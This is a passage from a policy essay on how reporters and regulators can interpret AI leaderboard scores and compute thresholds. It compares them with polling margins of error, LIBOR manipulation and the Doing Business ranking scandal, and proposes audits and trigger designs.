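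The British Polling Council requires its members to state, with every poll on how people will vote in a general election, that judging by recent elections there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within 4 points of the poll's figure. For a purely random sample of a thousand people, the equivalent margin would be about 2.6 points. The difference comes from errors that sampling theory leaves out, such as those caused by people refusing to answer. The council can measure the difference because every few years an election shows the true figure.

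An election shows how accurate the polls were, but no event reveals which model was the most capable in November 2026. Prediction markets don't solve this, because their contracts settle on the leaderboard itself and so can't show that it was wrong. Partial checks are possible. Arena could report how far scores typically move between launch and the 30,000th vote, and a benchmark's owner could report how far developers' own scores have been from independent ones. A statement such as "In the past year, 9 in 10 scores moved by no more than X points after launch" would be more useful to readers than a theoretical margin of error.

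A poll aims to represent a defined group, such as adults in Britain. The British Polling Council advises journalists to ignore any poll that anyone can join, however many thousands respond, because nobody knows whom the respondents represent. Applied strictly, this advice would mean ignoring Arena, which is open to anyone. However, the site doesn't claim to represent the public, and hiding the models' names removes one common source of bias. AAPOR's code is more flexible. It lets researchers publish a measure of precision for volunteer samples if they explain in detail the statistical model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. Arena's ±5 points describes how much the score would vary among similar visitors with similar questions. Benchmarks have a related problem, because there is no list of all programming work from which to draw 500 tasks at random.

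People answer nearly the same question in a voting poll as on a ballot, so a politician who learns to please poll respondents will probably also please voters. A developer that learns to please arena visitors, however, may get no better at the work its customers need. A margin of error doesn't account for this difference. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick did please the arena's visitors, and a narrow margin around its score would have made the announcement look more reliable than it was. A reporter who suspects selection or tuning has to say so in a separate sentence.

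Public opinion usually moves slowly, so pollsters treat a sudden change as noise until several polls confirm it. That caution makes sense for the ranking of the top few AI models, but it would have led reporters to miss the progress of the field as a whole. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. A story will mislead readers unless it says both that this week's change in first place means little and that the yearly trend is large.

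### The Model X announcement, rewritten

The invented press release read, "Model X is number one on the arena, traders give its maker a 90% chance of keeping the lead, and it was trained with 5 x 10^25 FLOP." Suppose the reporter finds that Model X has 1,531 points, give or take 9, and the previous leader, a rival's Model Y, has 1,526, give or take 5. Model X's 5-point lead is half the combined margin of 10. The maker admits it tried 12 versions. The market pays out on Arena's ranking on 31 December, and the FLOP figure is an outside estimate that could be off by a factor of three.

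A headline has room for only one of these findings, and the most important is that Model X hasn't clearly beaten anyone:

> Model X joins the leading AI models in a vote by website visitors

"Model X may be the world's best AI" would be worse despite the hedge, because readers can't tell from "may" what is in doubt, and the votes can't support "best."

The sentence in the story can fit the four details that matter most:

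> Model X is tied with Model Y at the top of Arena, which ranks AI models by which anonymous answers visitors prefer. Model X's maker says it tried 12 versions there and chose this one.

Writers can give the scores and their ranges in the next sentence and leave out the odds and the FLOP figure, since neither helps readers judge who leads.

An official needs the compute figure, because laws depend on it, and has more time to read than a newspaper's audience. A briefing note might run:

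> Model X is one of the leading AI models, but the launch figures don't show that it is the best one. On 3 December, Arena gave it 1,531 points (1,522 to 1,540) and Model Y 1,526 (1,521 to 1,531), which is too close to separate them. The scores measure what visitors to one website like, not accuracy or safety. The maker picked this version from 12, so its score may fall slightly as new votes come in. The 90% is the price of a bet on the same ranking, so we have given it no weight. The training compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is an outside estimate, and the true figure is probably between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but California's threshold of 10^26 falls inside it. We have asked the maker for the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and the number of training tokens. We have found no independent benchmark results yet, and will update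 this note when two organisations have published some.

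## Using the number in a rule or an official report

Officials can quote a number as background in a report, treat it as a reason to examine a model more closely, or write it into a law that places duties on a developer. The more a mistake would cost, the stronger the evidence has to be. Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous, H the cost of overlooking a dangerous one and C the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting makes sense when

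p > C / (C + H).

If H is $20 million and a closer review costs $1 million, the review is worthwhile once p passes 1/21, or about 5%. Legal duties that would cost the developer $20 million are worthwhile only once p passes 50%. Developers also have a much stronger reason to game a number that triggers legal duties than one that is only mentioned in a report, and Frankel and Kartik's model suggests relying less on a number when people will game it in response to that reliance.

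Even background use can mislead if officials mistake a missing score for a low one. Agarwal and Jain (2026) surveyed public scores for India's AI models in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. Agarwal is a senior official at an Indian government agency. Of the 12 organisations that a government programme supports, only Sarvam AI publishes results across several fields. Its largest model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that leading developers no longer report. It scored 11.2 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7. Agarwal and Jain conclude that public evidence often can't show whether Indian models are less capable or just have fewer published scores. A ministry can avoid the mistake by writing "no published score" where there is none.

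### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a set of interest rates that lenders and traders wrote into contracts worth at least $300 trillion, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). Every day, each bank on a panel of large banks stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The British Bankers' Association, the trade association that administered LIBOR, dropped the highest and lowest answers and published the average of the rest.

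Trimming limits how far one bank can move the average, but the bank can still move it. In an invented panel of eight banks, the honest answers run from 3.00% to 3.07% in steps of 0.01. Without the top two and bottom two, the average is 3.035%. If the bank at 3.07% answers 2.90% instead, the average falls to 3.025%. On a $10 billion contract over three months, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

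In June 2012 the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, ordered Barclays to pay $200 million (CFTC 2012). It found that Barclays' traders had routinely asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates for figures that suited their trading positions, from at least mid-2005 until autumn 2007 and sporadically into 2009. During the financial crisis, senior managers also told the submitters to report rates that were too low, because each bank's rate was public and a high one made the bank look weak.

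The Wheatley Review, which the British government commissioned after the Barclays case, recommended that banks back their answers with records of actual loans and that the administrator drop rates with too few loans behind them. It also recommended keeping each bank's answers private for three months, to make manipulation harder and keep banks from worrying about looking weak. It favored repairing LIBOR because replacing it quickly risked financial instability and lawsuits. But by 2017 British regulators doubted that LIBOR could last without an active market behind it. The last LIBOR rates came out on 30 September 2024, after more than a decade of work to move contracts to other rates, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

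The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, responded to the scandal with 19 recommended practices. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) groups them under four headings:

- **Governance.** One organisation answers for the number, even if others supply the data. It discloses its conflicts of interest, including those of its owners, and doesn't tie staff pay to the level of the number.
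- **Quality of the benchmark.** The number rests on real transactions between independent parties, and the administrator checks regularly that the market still exists.
- **Quality of the methodology.** The administrator publishes the method and its limits, explains planned changes in advance, and has a written plan for ending the benchmark. If firms submit data, a code of conduct encourages them to submit everything relevant.
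- **Accountability.** People who had no part in a decision hear complaints about it, an auditor checks the process, and the administrator keeps records for five years.

Benchmark administrators should state every year how far they comply with IOSCO's principles and explain any exceptions. IOSCO expects less of small benchmarks than of large ones, so a new AI leaderboard could start with the principles that are cheaper to follow.

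### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how improper changes had got into two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the changes.

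In October 2017 the team approved a final version that put China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but its neighbours in the ranking had improved more. Over the next few days staff tried other ways of calculating the ranking. Adding Hong Kong's data would have put China 70th. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have raised other countries too. In the end they looked for data points open to reasonable question and changed three, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th.

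The pressure came while the Bank was asking its members for more capital. The investigators attributed it to aides of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, but found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. Georgieva disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to a statement quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

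For the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia above Jordan on a list of the countries that had improved most. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on issues the ranking covered. Staff also left out three of Azerbaijan's reforms. A director brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Employees said this broke the Bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule.

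The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes three layers of data review, followed by meetings with managers. These checks did little to stop managers who outranked the reviewers and intervened after the review had ended. The Bank discontinued *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

An outside panel of experts had already advised scrapping the overall ratings and barring staff from paid consulting for governments, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Was Advised to Overhaul Report Ranking Nations* (2021). The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the panel had also heard of governments pressuring the people who supplied the data.

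### Checking Arena against the precedents

Prediction-market contracts already pay out based on Arena's ranking, so it serves as a financial benchmark, as LIBOR did, on a smaller scale. The table compares Arena's practices in late 2026 with rules that either precedent suggests.

| Rule | Reason from the precedents | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method and every change to it | World Bank staff had no written rule to point to | Largely met, with a public method, margins of error and a changelog |
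| Publish everything a contributor submits, after a delay if necessary | Selective submissions can distort a benchmark | Not met, since developers can withdraw variants without publishing the results |
| Keep paid services away from the ranking | The Bank sold advice to countries it ranked | In doubt, since Arena sells analysis to developers it ranks |
| Make sure staff gain nothing from a particular result | Barclays' traders influenced the bank's submissions | Officials would have to ask about pay and bets |
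| Show how little separates neighbouring ranks | Less than one point moved China seven places | Partly met, since the range of possible ranks appears beside an ordinary rank |
| Have outsiders hear complaints and audit the process | World Bank staff feared retaliation | Arena answered its 2025 critics itself, and officials would have to ask about audits |
| Plan for the ranking's end | Replacing LIBOR took over a decade | Officials would have to ask |

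Arena could fix most of the weak points without new technology. For now, its ranking is suitable as background if the margin of error is included, and a sudden jump in the ranking could justify a closer look at a model. The ranking would make a bad legal trigger even if Arena met every rule in the table, because entering a model is voluntary and a developer could stay off the site to avoid a legal duty.

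### Designing a trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. This rule is quick to apply, and it leaves the developer, who knows the most about the model, to argue otherwise. But developers will contest the presumption only when it hurts them, so they won't correct a compute figure that is too low. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only if it notices them.

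Suppose that a compute threshold and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 20% | 10% |
| Either indicator is enough | 4% | 19% |
| Both indicators must agree | 36% | 1% |

The choice also affects how easily developers can game the rule. A developer has to push both indicators down to escape if either can trigger the rule, but only one if both are required. The "either" rule therefore suits a trigger for review. The "both" rule protects developers better when heavy duties follow, but it is easy to game. If the indicators' errors overlap, the second one is less useful whichever rule is used.

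**Private holdouts.** *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) recommends secret questions, which developers can't train on, but warns that whoever holds the questions controls access, updates and scoring, and that outsiders have trouble telling whether the selection favoured anyone. The researchers also promote their own testing platform.

In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, secrecy can widen the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction as well as narrow it. The simulation covers 40 months and has six developers, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks. Every model has a level in each of six skills, such as reasoning and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of those levels, and customers' satisfaction is another average of them, weighted by what the customers need.

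When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on 3, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs in which language models made the companies' decisions. It widened because the private questions rewarded a somewhat different mix of skills. The clinical benchmark gives knowledge a weight of 65%, but developers had invested more in reasoning. If reasoning makes up the rest of the benchmark, an invented model with 40 points for knowledge and 60 for reasoning scores 0.65 × 40 + 0.35 × 60 = 47. If the private questions weight the two equally, it scores 50, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

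The consistent pattern disappeared when Dave and colleagues kept the mix of skills the same and hid only the results. The pattern also depended on the choice of tests. When the simulation began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs that used fixed rules instead of language models.

A simulation like this can show that an effect follows from its assumptions and which assumption produces it, but not how often the effect occurs on real leaderboards. Dave and colleagues chose the skills, the customers' needs and the difference between public and private questions. An official can still use the simulation to ask the owner of a private test how the test's mix of skills compares with the public version's.

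**Government-run tests.** A government can demand access to a model, keep its questions secret and operate without fees from developers. But the World Bank is also a public institution, and its staff changed figures for political reasons. A ministry that promotes its country's AI companies could come under similar pressure. The outside panel wanted a firewall around the ranking team and a permanent external review board. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping draft rankings inside the team until they were final, which would have kept China's 85th place from reaching the president's office before publication.

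**Random audits.** A regulator can deter false reports without auditing every report. Suppose a false report saves a developer $5 million and discovery would cost it $50 million. Cheating then loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If an audit detects 80% of the false reports it examines, the regulator has to audit about one report in eight. If only a few developers are near a threshold, it may be simpler to audit them all.

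Wohnig and colleagues propose a way to check whether a private test has been altered. The tester publishes a digital fingerprint of every question and answer in advance, then reveals a random selection, which anyone can compare with the fingerprints. If the tester had changed 5% of a large set, checking 60 random questions would reveal it about 95% of the time. Passing the check is evidence that the questions weren't altered, but it doesn't show that they were good.

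**Penalties for false reports.** US and British regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion between June 2012 and February 2013 over attempts to manipulate benchmark rates. Punishing individuals proved harder. A British court convicted the trader Tom Hayes in 2015 of conspiring to rig LIBOR and initially sentenced him to 14 years. The UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction in July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*. It held that a LIBOR submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter didn't really hold that opinion, and that the trial judge should have left that question to the jury. The court added that a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

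A law on AI would do better to require facts that can be checked against records, such as the number of chips used and the hours they ran, than an assessment of how capable a model is. Penalties can reduce disclosure. IOSCO heard warnings that heavy obligations would make banks stop submitting rates, and developers might stop publishing scores that no law requires, so penalties suit mandatory reports better than voluntary ones.

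A rule that relies on a benchmark should set a date for reviewing it. OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks in 2026, so a rule that named either would already need rewriting. A fixed review date makes legislators reconsider the number, but it also invites lobbying, and the Azerbaijan case shows that someone can time a revision to hurt a particular party. Announcing a change in one cycle and applying it in the next makes such timing harder. The rule should also specify what replaces the number if it is discontinued. The World Bank took five months after ending *Doing Business* to publish even a preliminary plan for a successor, according to its Independent Evaluation Group.

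### A simple number as a first filter

All these safeguards make a trigger slower and less certain. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but it can't predict how a regulator will weigh five indicators and a private test. Every extra indicator also gives lawyers something else to dispute, and a regulator that needs months to decide may finish after the developer has released the model.

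A simple number can still be useful if regulators use it only to choose which models to examine. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a regulator can examine 40. If it chose at random, it would find about two of the dangerous ones. If it used a compute threshold that picked out 40 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, it would find all eight. The threshold can be crude because the regulator uses the examination, not the number, to decide whether the heavy duties apply.

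The two dangerous models below the threshold are harder to find. If the regulator used five of its 40 examinations on random picks from the other 160 models, it would have only about a 6% chance of finding one. Choosing those five by public benchmark scores would be better. An inflated score would lead to one unnecessary examination, and a developer that wanted to look harmless would have to give up advertising how good its model is.
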